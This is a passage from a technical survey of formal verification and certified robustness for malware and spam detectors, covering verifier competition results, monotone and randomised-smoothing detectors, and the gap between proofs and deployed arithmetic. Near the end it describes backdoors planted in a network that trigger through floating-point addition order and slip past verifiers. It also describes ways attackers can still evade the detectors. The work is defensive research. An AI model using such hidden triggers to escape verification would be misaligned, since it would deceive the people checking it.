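The error rate varied greatly between benchmarks. On four benchmarks with two to five network inputs, SobolBox returned 201 correct "holds" answers and at most one false one. On safeNLP, which has 30 inputs, it returned 413 correct ones and at least 382 false ones. About 40% of all safeNLP properties were true, compared with about 51% or 52% of those for which SobolBox returned "holds", so that answer was very weak evidence that a property was true.

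In a second example, one of NNV's methods draws random inputs and estimates a range that should contain nearly all the outputs. In the 2026 version, Tumlin and colleagues set the method to guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, that an input drawn from the same distribution has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output in the range. They point out that the range may leave out the outputs of some inputs, and an attacker would look for those inputs.

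In 2025, NNV returned "holds" for 190 of 200 questions about image classifiers in the CIFAR-100 benchmark. No other tool proved more than 100, so NNV probably used this method. Other tools found counterexamples to 19 of the 190. NNV still came first on this benchmark under the exact rule.

A thorough search for adversarial examples can be much more reliable. One benchmark of small image-recognition transformers excludes images for which PGD with 1,000 random starts found an adversarial example, as well as images that simple linear bounds could already prove robust. No tool reported a valid counterexample for any of the 200 remaining images. α,β-CROWN, the best tool in the competition, confirmed the search result by proving robustness for 125 of them, but left the other 75 undecided.

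*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, 2025) shows how such a search can fail. It describes a training method that hides counterexamples in the networks. The correct answer to all 50 questions in the 2025 version was "violated". α,β-CROWN, whose team also made the benchmark, found every counterexample. NeuralSAT found 30 and wrongly returned "holds" for 12 others, while CORA found none and wrongly returned "holds" for 18. NeuralSAT and CORA both use sound methods, so the likely causes are programming or rounding errors.

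A "holds" result is therefore only as reliable as the verifier's software. But NeuralSAT gave 17 incorrect answers in the main track against 1,370 correct proofs, an error rate of about 1%, and α,β-CROWN gave no incorrect answers. SobolBox's errors came from a search that was too weak, which better programming alone would not fix.

### Proofs about malware classifiers

Robinette and colleagues present their 2024 study as the first application of formal verification to neural networks that classify malware. They used two datasets. BODMAS contains 57,293 malicious and 77,142 harmless files, each described by 2,381 features. Malimg contains 9,339 malware samples from 25 families, drawn as grey images with one pixel per byte. They trained three networks on each dataset, one without a hidden layer and two with one small hidden layer. All six classified at least 98% of ordinary test samples correctly.

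For BODMAS, they selected 100 files, of which about 43% were malicious, and defined the permitted changes as a percentage of each feature's range. NNV first tried 500 random versions of each file. If the classifier got all of them right, NNV computed approximate bounds and then tighter ones. The second tool, nnenum, uses a complete method. It proved these shares of the files robust:

| Permitted change | No hidden layer | Hidden layer of 16 units |
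|---|---|---|
| All features, by 0.01% | 94% | 100% |
| All features, by 0.1% | 19% | 34% |
| Continuous and discrete features, by 0.1% | 96% | 100% |
| Discrete features, by 1% | 68% | 92% |
| Continuous features, by 10% | 56% | 82% |

Either tool took about a second or less per file on average. The results depend heavily on which features the attacker may change. For the simplest network, limiting the 0.1% changes to continuous and discrete features raised the share of files proved robust from 19% to 96%, but only 39 of the 2,381 features are in those two groups, according to the paper's list. This network has no ReLUs, so linear bounds on it are exact. The 81% of files without a proof must therefore either have a counterexample or have been misclassified before any change, so more powerful verification could not have raised the 19%.

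These figures also include harmless files that stay classified as harmless. To know how well a detector resists evasion, an operator needs the share for malicious files alone.

Proofs for the image classifiers took much longer. The researchers tested 125 images and let every pixel change by up to 1/255, 2/255 or 3/255. At the smallest limit, the tools proved the classifiers robust on 85% to 94% of the images, depending on the network, and at the largest on 62% to 82%. On the largest network, NNV's average time per image rose from 85 seconds to 710 as the limit grew. At 710 seconds each, 125 images take about a day. nnenum stayed near 40 seconds per image.

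Results differ widely between malware families, which the averages don't show. At 2/255, NNV proved all five samples robust for most families, but none of the five Autorun.K samples on any of the three networks. Adding families that are easy to verify would raise the average without making Autorun.K any harder to disguise.

The tools have improved since then. If MalBeWare contains the same image classifiers, α,β-CROWN settled all 150 questions about them in 2025, within time limits that averaged at most 144 seconds. However, it ran on different hardware, and the permitted changes may have been different.

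NNV3, the version of NNV published in September 2026, adds a malware benchmark that permits more realistic changes to a file, such as editing parts that never run or appending harmless bytes. Tumlin and colleagues cite the 2024 study for this benchmark but report no new figures for the share of malware cases proved robust or the time the proofs took. *A Malware Detection Model as a Benchmark for Neural Network Verification* (2026) provides another malware detection model in the formats that verifiers use.

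### How far proofs scale

Parameter counts give only a rough idea of what verifiers can handle. In the secondary track of the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN settled all 18 questions about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, 17 of them by proof. But some of those questions allowed only one pixel to change, and the 68-million-parameter network in the main track has five inputs. A much smaller network can be harder to verify if the attacker can change thousands of inputs and many ReLUs can switch on or off.

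Malware classifiers used in research have few enough parameters for existing verifiers to handle, but the number of inputs may be a greater obstacle. MalConv, a well-known research detector that reads raw files, accepts about two million bytes, nearly 500 times as many inputs as the MalBeWare networks. Each sample also needs its own local proof. At nnenum's rate of about 40 seconds per image, checking 100,000 samples would take about a month and a half on one computer, though an operator could divide the work among many.

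Classifiers built from language models far exceed these sizes. The small image-recognition transformers in the 2025 competition have at most 76,000 parameters, and their developers had reduced the number of layers to make verification feasible. Even then, the best tool left more than a third of the questions undecided. Llama Guard, a classifier that Meta built from Llama 2 to screen requests to AI systems, has 7 billion parameters, about 90,000 times as many. NNV3 also does not yet support attention, which these models use to relate the words in a text to each other.

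## Detectors designed so that robustness can be proved

The verifiers described so far try to prove properties of finished detectors. Developers can also design a detector to have a property they want. Some check the detector during training and repair every violation, some choose an architecture that guarantees the property, and some run the detector on copies of each input with random noise added and take the most common result. These methods usually reduce accuracy, by anywhere from very little to a great deal.

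### Why proofs about known malware go out of date

Because each local proof covers only one sample, evaluators report the share of test samples for which a proof succeeds. That share is a fair estimate for future malware only if future malware resembles the test set. The resemblance can fade within a year, as it did for McFadden and colleagues' Android detectors. Robinette and colleagues obtained no proofs for the Autorun.K family at a limit of 2/255. If half of next month's malware came from a family like that, a detector's proved share would fall from 90% to about 45%, although every old proof would still be correct. An attacker can cause the same drop deliberately by starting from samples around which the detector is not robust.

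*Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, by Yizheng Chen and colleagues, avoids the problem by proving global properties, which are not tied to any particular sample. Such a property stays true unless the detector changes, although new malware may still lower the detection rate.

### Three properties and the attacks they rule out

Chen and colleagues define their properties on a detector that flags an input when its score $s(x)$ is at least 0. The first is *monotonicity*. For a chosen feature $j$,

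$$\forall x, x' : \; \big(x_j \le x'_j \;\text{ and }\; x_i = x'_i \text{ for all } i \ne j\big) \;\Rightarrow\; s(x) \le s(x').$$

If a detector is monotone in feature $j$, increasing that feature alone never lowers the score. If it is monotone in every feature that padding can raise, attackers can't lower a malware file's score by padding it with harmless-looking content. They have to remove something instead, which is harder and may break the malware.

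The researchers also used the reverse constraint, requiring that a spam account's score never rise as its number of followers grows, because followers cost money. They analysed 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts on an underground forum and found that prices rose with the number of followers. Accounts with names of up to four characters sold for an average of $1,598, compared with $298 for those with longer names. An attacker can still lower the score by paying more for a better account.

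*Stability* limits how much any one feature can matter:

$$\forall x, x' : \; \big(x_i = x'_i \text{ for all } i \ne j\big) \;\Rightarrow\; |s(x) - s(x')| \le c.$$

The attacker can set feature $j$ to any value, and the score still moves by at most $c$. This property suits features that take almost no effort to change, such as the number of tweets or the length of a profile description. The protection it gives depends on $c$, which the researchers set to 8 for the two Twitter detectors. Stability alone then guarantees that changing one such feature cannot hide an account only if the account's score is at least 8, which is a probability of 99.97% under the usual sigmoid function.

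The *high-confidence property* protects the inputs about which the detector is most certain. For a set $J$ of cheap features and a confidence level $\delta$,

$$\forall x, x' : \; \big(x_i = x'_i \text{ for all } i \notin J \;\text{ and }\; g(s(x)) \ge \delta\big) \;\Rightarrow\; s(x') \ge 0,$$

where $g$ turns a score into a probability. With $\delta$ at 98%, an attacker who changes only cheap features cannot get a confidently flagged input past the detector. One example is a website that secretly mines cryptocurrency on its visitors' computers and renames a hash function to avoid a list of known names. The detector can still use the list for borderline cases, where it adds accuracy.

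The researchers define two further properties. *Redundancy* requires an attacker to change features from several groups that are cheap to change, all at once, to hide a confidently flagged input. The *small-neighbourhood* property limits how much the score can change when every feature shifts slightly.

### Training with a verifier in the loop

The detector is a set of rules, each of which adds a number to the score when all its conditions hold. In the paper's example, the detector looks for secret mining by checking whether a site uses WebAssembly (a format for running fast code in a browser) and how many web workers it runs. One rule adds −1.99 if the site does not use WebAssembly and runs at most one web worker. The developers want a score that never falls as the number of web workers rises.

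The verifier represents two arbitrary inputs at once. It doesn't need to try every value, because the score depends only on which conditions each input meets, and there are finitely many combinations. It assigns each condition a variable that is 0 or 1, adds the requirement that the two inputs *violate* the property, and passes the problem to an integer linear programming solver. In the example, the solver returns two sites that both use WebAssembly, and the site with three web workers scores lower than the site with one.

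The program then turns this violation into a constraint. If the active rules add up to $R_1$ for the site with one worker and $R_2$ for the site with three, the constraint is

$$R_1 \le R_2.$$

The constraint applies to every pair of sites that activates the same rules, so one counterexample removes a whole class of violations. The program retrains the detector for one pass through the data. It adjusts the rules to fit the training examples, then moves their values to the nearest ones that satisfy every constraint collected so far. In the example, the solver finds no violation in the new detector, so training stops. For a full-sized detector, the program repeats this until the check passes, adds more rules to improve accuracy, and starts checking again. It reports failure if the constraints contradict one another.

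The solver searches for counterexamples and proves robustness in a single procedure. It looks for a violating pair and either finds one, which the program uses for training, or proves that none exists. An ordinary audit also looks for violating pairs, but it does not prove that there are none.

For comparison, the researchers trained 13 neural networks for one property each, relying only on PGD search to find violations during training. When they ran PGD again from ten random starting points, they found violations in 11 of the networks and marked the other two "unknown". However, the comparison is between neural networks and rule-based detectors, and the latter had the advantage of being small. The largest has ten trees of depth five, or at most 320 rules, which is few enough for an exact solver.

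### What the properties cost, and what attackers can still do

The researchers tested the method on 4,000 websites (half of which secretly mined cryptocurrency), 40,000 Twitter accounts and 422,672 records of links posted on Twitter. The table compares the resulting detectors with an unconstrained one built with XGBoost, a standard program for training ensembles of decision trees. Each cell gives the detection rate and the false-positive rate.

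| Task | No guaranteed property | One property | All properties together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret mining | 100% / 0.3% | 100% / 0.3% | 100% / 3.2% (four) |
| Spam accounts | 87.0% / 2.3% | 83.2–86.1% / 2.1–3.2% | 81.6% / 2.4% (five) |
| Spam links | 99.0% / 1.5% | 92.9–97.6% / 2.8–5.4% | Not reported |

Guaranteeing all five properties lowered the spam-account detector's detection rate by 5.4 percentage points and raised its false-positive rate by 0.1. It misses 184 of every 1,000 spam accounts instead of 130, about 42% more. For the secret-mining detector, the guarantees instead increased false alarms from 3 to about 32 per 1,000 harmless sites.

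Some of the loss in accuracy comes from the training method, not from the properties. With XGBoost's own monotonicity option, the spam-link detector caught 99.4% at a false-positive rate of 1.7%, compared with 96.3% and 3.5% for the rule-based version, but that option handles no other property. Leaving out cheap features is worse than limiting them. A spam-link detector without them caught only 79.9%, while the one with the high-confidence property caught 97.6%, though with a false-positive rate of 5.4%. Detectors with these properties also take longer to train. The median was 25 minutes for the mining detectors, 29 hours for spam accounts and three days for spam links, compared with about a minute for an ordinary XGBoost model.

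A verified property can also hold only because no input meets its condition. In the mining detector with all four properties, changing one of the seven features moves the score by at most 0.1, so the scores of any two sites differ by at most 0.7. Since the detector gives some sites a score below 0, every site must score below 0.7, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of about 67%. No site can reach 98% confidence, so the high-confidence property doesn't apply to any site.

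Spammers can still evade the spam-account detector in several ways. About 18% of the spam accounts in the test data get through without any changes. The high-confidence and redundancy properties don't cover accounts flagged with less than 98% confidence. Even for accounts flagged more confidently, the high-confidence property covers a change to only one cheap feature at a time, and redundancy covers changes within a single group of features, so neither covers a spammer who alters both the tweeting rate and the share of tweets with links. Monotonicity, by design, still allows evasion by expensive means, such as buying an older account or one with more followers. Someone secretly mining cryptocurrency can use fewer web workers, which lowers the detection score but also slows the mining.

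### Malware detectors that are monotone throughout

A malware author has more freedom than a spammer, because nobody looks at the bytes of a program before running it. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, therefore put no limit on the size of a change. Their threat model is a list of transformations that the attacker may apply any number of times. They write $P \preceq P'$ when those transformations can turn program $P$ into program $P'$, and call a detector robust if

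$$P \preceq P' \;\text{ and }\; s(\phi(P)) \ge t \;\Rightarrow\; s(\phi(P')) \ge t,$$

where $\phi$ computes the features. No sequence of permitted transformations can then turn a flagged program into an unflagged one.

Their design uses features that the permitted transformations can raise but never lower, and a classifier whose score never falls when a feature rises. These transformations therefore cannot lower the score, which gives a two-line proof of robustness that requires no solver.

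Finding such features is the hard part. The researchers chose 40 by hand, including the number of sections in a file, the number of functions it imports and signs that someone has removed its digital signature. They argue that an attacker without the malware's source code cannot easily reduce these. An attacker can easily reduce many other common features. For example, an attacker may be unable to delete readable text from a program but can lower the *proportion* of any one character by adding text made of other characters.

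EMBER is a widely used set of 2,381 features. The researchers trained on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 harmless Windows programs, and tested on 55,000 malicious and 4,611 harmless ones. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a random malicious program scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. For each detector, they then took 200 malware samples it had correctly flagged and attacked them with eight published attacks, each limited to 60 seconds.

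| Detector | Features | Guarantee | AUC | Samples that resisted all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | EMBER | No | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Boosted trees | 40 chosen by hand | No | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 40 chosen by hand | Yes | 76.2% | 100% |
| Neural network | 40 chosen by hand | No | 89.9% | 100% |
| Monotone neural network | 40 chosen by hand | Yes | 69.0% | 100% |

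Switching to the 40 features lowered the boosted trees' AUC by about 5 points and stopped nearly all the attacks. Making the classifier monotone as well lowered AUC by another 16 points, a much larger drop than Chen and colleagues' detectors had. A likely reason is that a fully monotone detector cannot use anything an attacker could add as evidence that a program is harmless. Harmless programs also have many sections and imports, and this detector has to treat both as suspicious or ignore them. The spam-account detector, by contrast, was monotone in only six of its 15 features.

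An audit and a proof can lead to different choices between the two neural networks. No attack succeeded against either, so someone who relied on the audit would choose the ordinary network, whose AUC is 21 points higher. But the audit is fairly weak evidence. By the rule of three described earlier, 200 tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5% against these eight attacks, and they don't measure the failure rate against others. Gimenez and colleagues prefer a random forest without the guarantee, which had an AUC of 94.6% and resisted the attacks on 98.5% of samples.

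They also prove a converse, that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone classifier applied to suitably processed features. In principle, then, requiring monotonicity need not reduce accuracy. But the proof allows the processed feature to be the robust detector's own score, so it doesn't show how to find good features without already having a robust detector.

Their second system, ERDALT, tries to learn the processing from examples of attacks. For instance, if attackers swap one system call for an equivalent one, it can learn to count the two calls together, so the swap changes nothing. ERDALT reached an AUC of 93.0% and resisted the attacks on 96.0% of samples. Its robustness would be guaranteed if the training examples covered every effect that the attacker's transformations can have on the features. Because they may not, the researchers call it only empirically robust.

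### A guarantee obtained by sampling

*Randomised smoothing* can give almost any classifier, however large, a robustness guarantee by changing how it is used. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves exactly how robust this vote is when the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every feature.

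Suppose that a detector would flag a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, with $p$ above one half. If an attacker moves the input a short distance, the new cloud of noisy copies largely overlaps the old one, so the vote cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case. After a move of length $d$, the share that the detector flags is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

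where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above one half, and the verdict stays the same, as long as $d$ is less than the *certified radius*

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is about 0.64. The length $d$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the features, so the attacker can reach the same length by changing one feature a lot or many features a little.

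Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the system instead uses a lower confidence bound estimated from a sample of noisy copies. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023), Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and a confidence level of 99.9%, which leaves a 0.1% chance that a certificate is false. An operator who issued 100,000 certificates at that level could expect up to 100 false ones.

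This use of sampling avoids the main weakness of random tests, which support no claim about inputs that an attacker picks. The defender samples to measure the vote at one input, and the theorem extends the result to every input within the radius. The 0.1% is the chance of bad luck in the defender's own draws, and the attacker cannot influence it through the choice of input. However, the guarantee applies to the vote over all possible noisy copies, while the system in use votes over a finite sample and can occasionally give a different answer.

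Certifying a large radius takes many noisy copies of the input. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) reports that a radius of $4\sigma$ at 99.9% confidence requires about 100,000 copies. With 50 copies, even a unanimous vote supports only about $1.1\sigma$. The underlying classifier must also classify noisy inputs correctly, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that useful certificates usually require training on noisy data. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the input. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifiers were 67% accurate with $\sigma$ at 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0.

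### Smoothing applied to malware

Gaussian noise makes little sense for the bytes of a program, because each byte is a code and not a quantity. In 2023, researchers published two ways around this. Saha, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *DRSM*, divided each file into equal windows, had the MalConv detector classify each window separately, and took the majority verdict. An attacker who changes one continuous stretch of $p$ bytes can affect at most

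$$\Delta = \left\lceil \frac{p}{w} \right\rceil + 1$$

windows of $w$ bytes. Each affected window can take one vote from one side and give it to the other, so the verdict is safe if the winning side leads by more than $2\Delta$ votes. With 20 windows and a stretch no longer than one window, $\Delta$ is 2, and at least 13 windows have to vote "malicious". There is no random noise, so the certificate has no confidence level and no chance of being false through bad luck. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes a similar vote over consecutive chunks of a file.

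The vote barely reduced accuracy, with 98.18% of files classified correctly, compared with 98.61% for MalConv alone. An earlier defence that made MalConv partly monotone had reached only 88.36%. But *certified accuracy*, the share of files that are both correctly classified and covered by a certificate, was at most 53.97%, and it fell as the stretch of the file that the attacker could change grew longer. The certificate also assumes that all the changes are in one place.

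Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, dropped that assumption. Their system deletes each byte at random with a high probability $q$, classifies what is left, and repeats this about a thousand times. Suppose that an attacker overwrites $r$ bytes. With probability $q^r$, the random deletion removes all of them, and what remains is identical to what would have remained of the original file. The overwritten bytes can therefore reduce the share $p$ of "malicious" votes by at most $1 - q^r$, and the verdict holds while

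$$p - 1 + q^r \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Huang and colleagues proved that the same limit covers any mixture of $r$ insertions, deletions and substitutions, anywhere in the file. They tested the method on two collections of Windows programs.

| Dataset | Chance of deleting each byte | Accuracy | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | No smoothing | 98.9% | None |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
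| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |
| VTFeed | No smoothing | 98.9% | None |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 bytes |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes |

The same guarantee lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on Sleipnir2 and by 12 points on VTFeed, so a developer cannot assume that the loss measured on one collection will apply to another. The radii are also close to the method's maximum. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, a unanimous vote yields a radius of 138 bytes and the median was 137, so a better classifier or a larger sample could hardly increase it, and deleting more bytes lowers accuracy. Because attackers rarely want a harmless file flagged, the researchers shifted the voting threshold to favour the "malicious" verdict, which raised the median radius for malware to as much as 582 bytes at the same accuracy.

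A radius of 137 bytes is large by some measures and small by others. A 128-byte certificate around a 10-kilobyte file covers more than $10^{606}$ different files, far more than any search could test. Huang and colleagues also found that 83% of the matches made by a widely used set of hand-written malware rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes. But 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of a typical file in the collection, and when they ran six published attacks with no cap on the number of edits, four went well beyond the certified radius. Gimenez and colleagues make the same objection to smoothing in general, since a malware author has little reason to keep changes small. Smoothing covers every kind of change up to a certain size, while a monotone detector covers changes of any size, but only the kinds in its threat model.

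A more recent system appears to provide a certificate without reducing accuracy. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a smoothed detector that uses the EMBER features. The system makes 50 copies of each file's features, sets some groups of features to zero, adds Gaussian noise to some of the rest and takes a vote over the detector's classifications. Accuracy was 99.81%, against 99.75% without smoothing. In the paper's illustration, the detector classifies 90 of 100 copies as malicious, the lower confidence bound on that share is 0.78, and with $\sigma = 0.3$ the certified radius is 0.23.

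That radius comes from Cohen and colleagues' formula, which requires noise on every feature. With Giri and colleagues' main training settings, each copy keeps 80% of the feature groups and has noise added to only a tenth of the features in them, so any given feature is unchanged in about 72% of copies. Suppose the underlying detector's verdict depends on one feature that lies just above a cut-off. If the detector classified nearly every copy as malicious, the formula would give a positive radius. That radius would be wrong, because a tiny reduction in the feature would change the verdict on all the copies that contain it unchanged.

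Their attack tests don't fill the gap. A tool that rewrites a program's code without changing its behaviour barely affected even the unsmoothed detector, which still caught 99.80% of the rewritten malware. The smoothed detector had a large advantage only when the researchers added random disturbances to the features, whereas an attacker would choose the changes deliberately. To certify this system, they would need a theorem for the noise it actually uses, like the one Huang and colleagues derived for random deletion.

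## What a proof about a detector leaves out

A robustness proof is about a mathematical function, a set of inputs and a threshold. An organisation deploys a program that reads files or traffic, runs on particular hardware and changes with every update. The proof applies to that program only as far as the program matches the mathematical description, and the two can differ at every step from the specification to the hardware.

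### Why "malicious" has no formula

To prove that a detector flags all malware, a verifier would need a mathematical definition of malware, and people don't agree on one. Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* gives the example of a program that replaces the advertisements in web pages. It may be malware, an ad blocker that the user installed on purpose, or a nuisance that the user knowingly accepted in exchange for something else.

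Even when a property is precisely defined, it may be impossible to write a procedure that always detects it correctly. Fred Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. He proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it is a virus. Suppose a procedure $D$ were always correct. Someone could write a program that runs $D$ on its own code, does nothing if $D$ returns "virus", and infects other programs if $D$ returns "not a virus". Either result would be wrong, so $D$ cannot exist. Similar arguments apply to almost any question about what a program will do. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list several such questions from malware analysis, including whether a program hides behaviour that only a trigger sets off.

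This theorem implies that a detector that always gives an answer must be wrong about some programs, but its errors could all be false alarms. As Evans points out, a detector that flags everything never misses a virus. The theorem therefore does not show that every detector can be evaded. Cohen himself noted that for any particular virus, some scheme can detect it.

The theorem also doesn't rule out proofs about a fixed classifier. A verifier checks whether a fixed formula, made of a finite number of additions, multiplications and ReLUs, stays above a threshold on a given set of inputs. It doesn't have to determine what a file would do if someone ran it. Wurm's co-NP-completeness result, described earlier, means that a program can always complete this check, although it can take very long.

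The theorem matters for the choice of that set because the set $S$ defined at the start contains the permitted versions of a sample that are *still harmful*. Cohen also proved that no procedure can decide in general whether two altered versions of a program are equivalent, and deciding whether an altered sample is still harmful runs into the same difficulty. Real computers have finite memory, so a program could in principle settle such questions by checking every possible state. This is impractical because even 16 kilobytes of memory allow $2^{131072}$ states, a number with more than 39,000 digits (Evans, who uses this example, mistakenly gives 81).

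A person therefore has to write down a substitute set $B$ that a verifier can handle. Proving that the detector flags everything in $B$ shows that it flags every harmful version only if

$$S \subseteq B.$$

Neural-network verifiers take $B$ as given and do not check this condition.

### Permitted sets that miss real changes

Suppose a detector's inputs are the shares of a file taken up by each of the 256 possible byte values, and $B$ allows each share to change by up to five percentage points. If 20% of the bytes in a 100-kilobyte program are zeros, appending another 100 kilobytes of zeros raises that share to 60%. This edit is easy to make and usually leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, but the result lies far outside $B$. $B$ also contains points at which all 256 shares have risen, which no file can match because the shares must add up to 100%.

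A proof that covers impossible points is still valid, because it also covers the possible ones. But some proofs fail only because the detector gets an impossible point wrong. The altered network flows that broke arithmetic identities in Zaro's tests are impossible points.

Omitted points are more dangerous, because the verifier still returns "holds". A proof for a set also covers every smaller set inside it, so a developer can raise the share of samples proved robust by permitting fewer changes. The proved share for Robinette and colleagues' simplest network could rise from 19% to 96% this way. The 96% figure is useful only if an attacker can edit a file without changing any of the 2,342 features that the smaller set holds fixed, but edits to real programs often have side effects.

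Making $B$ larger has a drawback too. A box wide enough to include the padded file above must let the share of zeros change by 40 points. If the other 255 shares could change as much, most detectors would have real or imaginary counterexamples somewhere in the box. Gimenez and colleagues avoided boxes by listing transformations that the attacker may apply any number of times. Their approach handles padding of any length, but it doesn't cover transformations missing from the list.

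### Checking detection rules against a written threat model

In most robustness proofs, the threat model is a number such as 0.1%, and it is hard to tell which real attacks that number covers. In *Bridging Threat Models and Detections*, Prelipcean and Dima (2025) instead used human-readable specifications of eight real attack campaigns. They checked hand-written detection rules rather than a learned model, taking the rules from a commercial security product that monitors an organisation's computers.

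Each specification is an *attack tree*, which breaks an attack into steps. An OR node succeeds if any one of its branches does. An AND node needs all its branches, in any order, and a sequential AND needs them in a fixed order. For an attack that consists of opening a document, running a macro and contacting a server, a sequential AND allows one sequence and an ordinary AND allows six. A tree $A$ therefore defines a finite set of sequences, $\mathcal{T}(A)$.

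The researchers translated both the tree and the rules into a common modelling language and compared them with CADP, a toolbox for verifying systems in which many things happen at once. The main property is

$$\mathcal{T}(A) \subseteq \mathrm{Traces}(R),$$

where $\mathrm{Traces}(R)$ is the set of sequences that the rules $R$ recognise. If it holds, the rules cover every version of the attack in the tree. If the two sets are equal, the rules also recognise nothing beyond the tree.

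Such a proof can cover far more cases than a test could. A synthetic example with 19 steps that can occur in any order has about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ possible sequences. CADP took 9.2 seconds to compare the tree with the rules. A tester who replayed one sequence per second would need almost four billion years.

The checks exposed gaps in the product's rules. For BlackCat, a ransomware campaign, the product had five separate alerts and nothing to connect them. CADP found gaps in their coverage, and the researchers improved the rules. They do not specify which steps the rules had missed, but their list of BlackCat's steps includes forging login tickets, which has no obvious counterpart among the five alerts. For Emotet, malware that prepares the way for later attacks, they extended the rules over several rounds of checking until the rules covered the whole tree and more. For Gamaredon, a phishing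 campaign, they improved a rule about macros and confirmed that the rules matched the tree exactly. Their summary mentions no gaps for the other five campaigns. The study does not report how many sequences the original rules missed or the detection rates before and after the repairs, so it does not show how much protection the changes added.

All these results depend on the trees. Prelipcean and Dima acknowledge that verification "cannot compensate for incomplete or imprecise modeling", and that their method does not cover new kinds of attack or attacks made up entirely of ordinary system actions. Suppose the tree for the macro attack leaves out a variant in which the victim runs a script directly. The rules may miss that variant, and CADP will still report full coverage, because the variant is not in $\mathcal{T}(A)$.

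The appendix seems to contain a real example. It gives the rules for LokiBot, a program that steals passwords, and the models that CADP compared. The final rule raises an alarm only if four flags are set: a process with a known name in the temporary folder, a suspicious file extension, a registry entry that restarts the malware, and contact with a known control server. The fourth flag is missing from both the model of the rules and the attack tree. CADP reported the two as equivalent in about a quarter of a second. If the printed listings are complete, a LokiBot sample that contacts a server missing from the vendor's list would never trigger the real rule, and the proof would still be correct.

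The process name in the model also has two letters swapped compared with the rule. This may be only a misprint, but the check could not have caught it, because each step in the tree produces the event "flag set". The proof does not cover whether the software on a real computer would recognise the process and set the flag.

### When a computer's arithmetic differs from the proof's

Even a perfect specification usually describes a network that calculates with real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest. In the common 64-bit format,

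$$(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53} = 0, \qquad (2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1 = 1.$$

In double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to $2^{53}$ gives $2^{53}$ because the 1 is lost to rounding, so the result of a longer sum can depend on the order of the additions. A neural network adds up thousands of products, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the network handles at once. On some systems the order varies from run to run.

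Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact, real-number output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network can produce. They proved that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness, even for a network that only adds its inputs. Interval bounds are practically sound if the verifier adds in the same order and with the same precision as the deployed network, but may not be if that order is unknown or varies.

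To test real verifiers, researchers planted backdoors in a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each backdoor depends on a sum whose result varies with the machine. The hardest one adds 512 ones, then a very large number $\omega$, then $-\omega$. Added from left to right, the terms total 512, which is the exact answer. If the computer adds $\omega$ first, it loses each 1 to rounding, and the total is 0. A total of 0 makes the network give wrong answers. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in normal operation and 0.11% once the backdoor was active.

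The researchers ran eight verifiers in ten set-ups, including β-CROWN, one of the methods behind the competition winner α,β-CROWN. A verifier was counted as catching a backdoor if it failed to certify any of 100 test images. They also ran the networks with the three order-based backdoors in eight computing environments.

| Backdoor depends on | Set-ups that caught it (of 10) | Environments that activated it (of 8) |
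|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | 0 | Tested separately: active in the targeted precision |
| Order of addition, easy version | 10 | 5 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 4 | 1 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 0 | 0 |

With the easy version, one environment gave 0.11% accuracy when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them ten at a time. The software library, the graphics processor and the weights were the same.

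These attacks are deliberate, and the attacker must control the weights, like the dishonest trainer in Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems. In a network without a backdoor, rounding usually shifts the score very slightly, which matters only for inputs that score almost exactly at the threshold. The two-feature detector from earlier has a minimum score of 1 and a threshold of 0.8, and rounding errors could not close that gap. A developer can guard against rounding by proving that the score stays above the threshold by more than the largest possible rounding error. In the backdoored networks, the rounding error in one sum was as large as 512.

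An organisation that buys a detector and a certificate together has more reason to worry. It can ask the vendor to keep the order and precision of the calculations fixed, and then use a verifier that follows them exactly. Szász and colleagues think practically sound verifiers will need strong assumptions like these, because covering every possible order would take too much computation to be practical, but they have not built such a verifier.

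Testing the deployed network avoids the mismatch because the test uses the machine's own arithmetic. An ordinary accuracy test would have revealed the easy backdoor at once in the five environments that activated it, but it would have missed the hardest one, which none of the eight environments activated. A future change of hardware or software might still activate that backdoor.

### Errors in the program that issues the certificate

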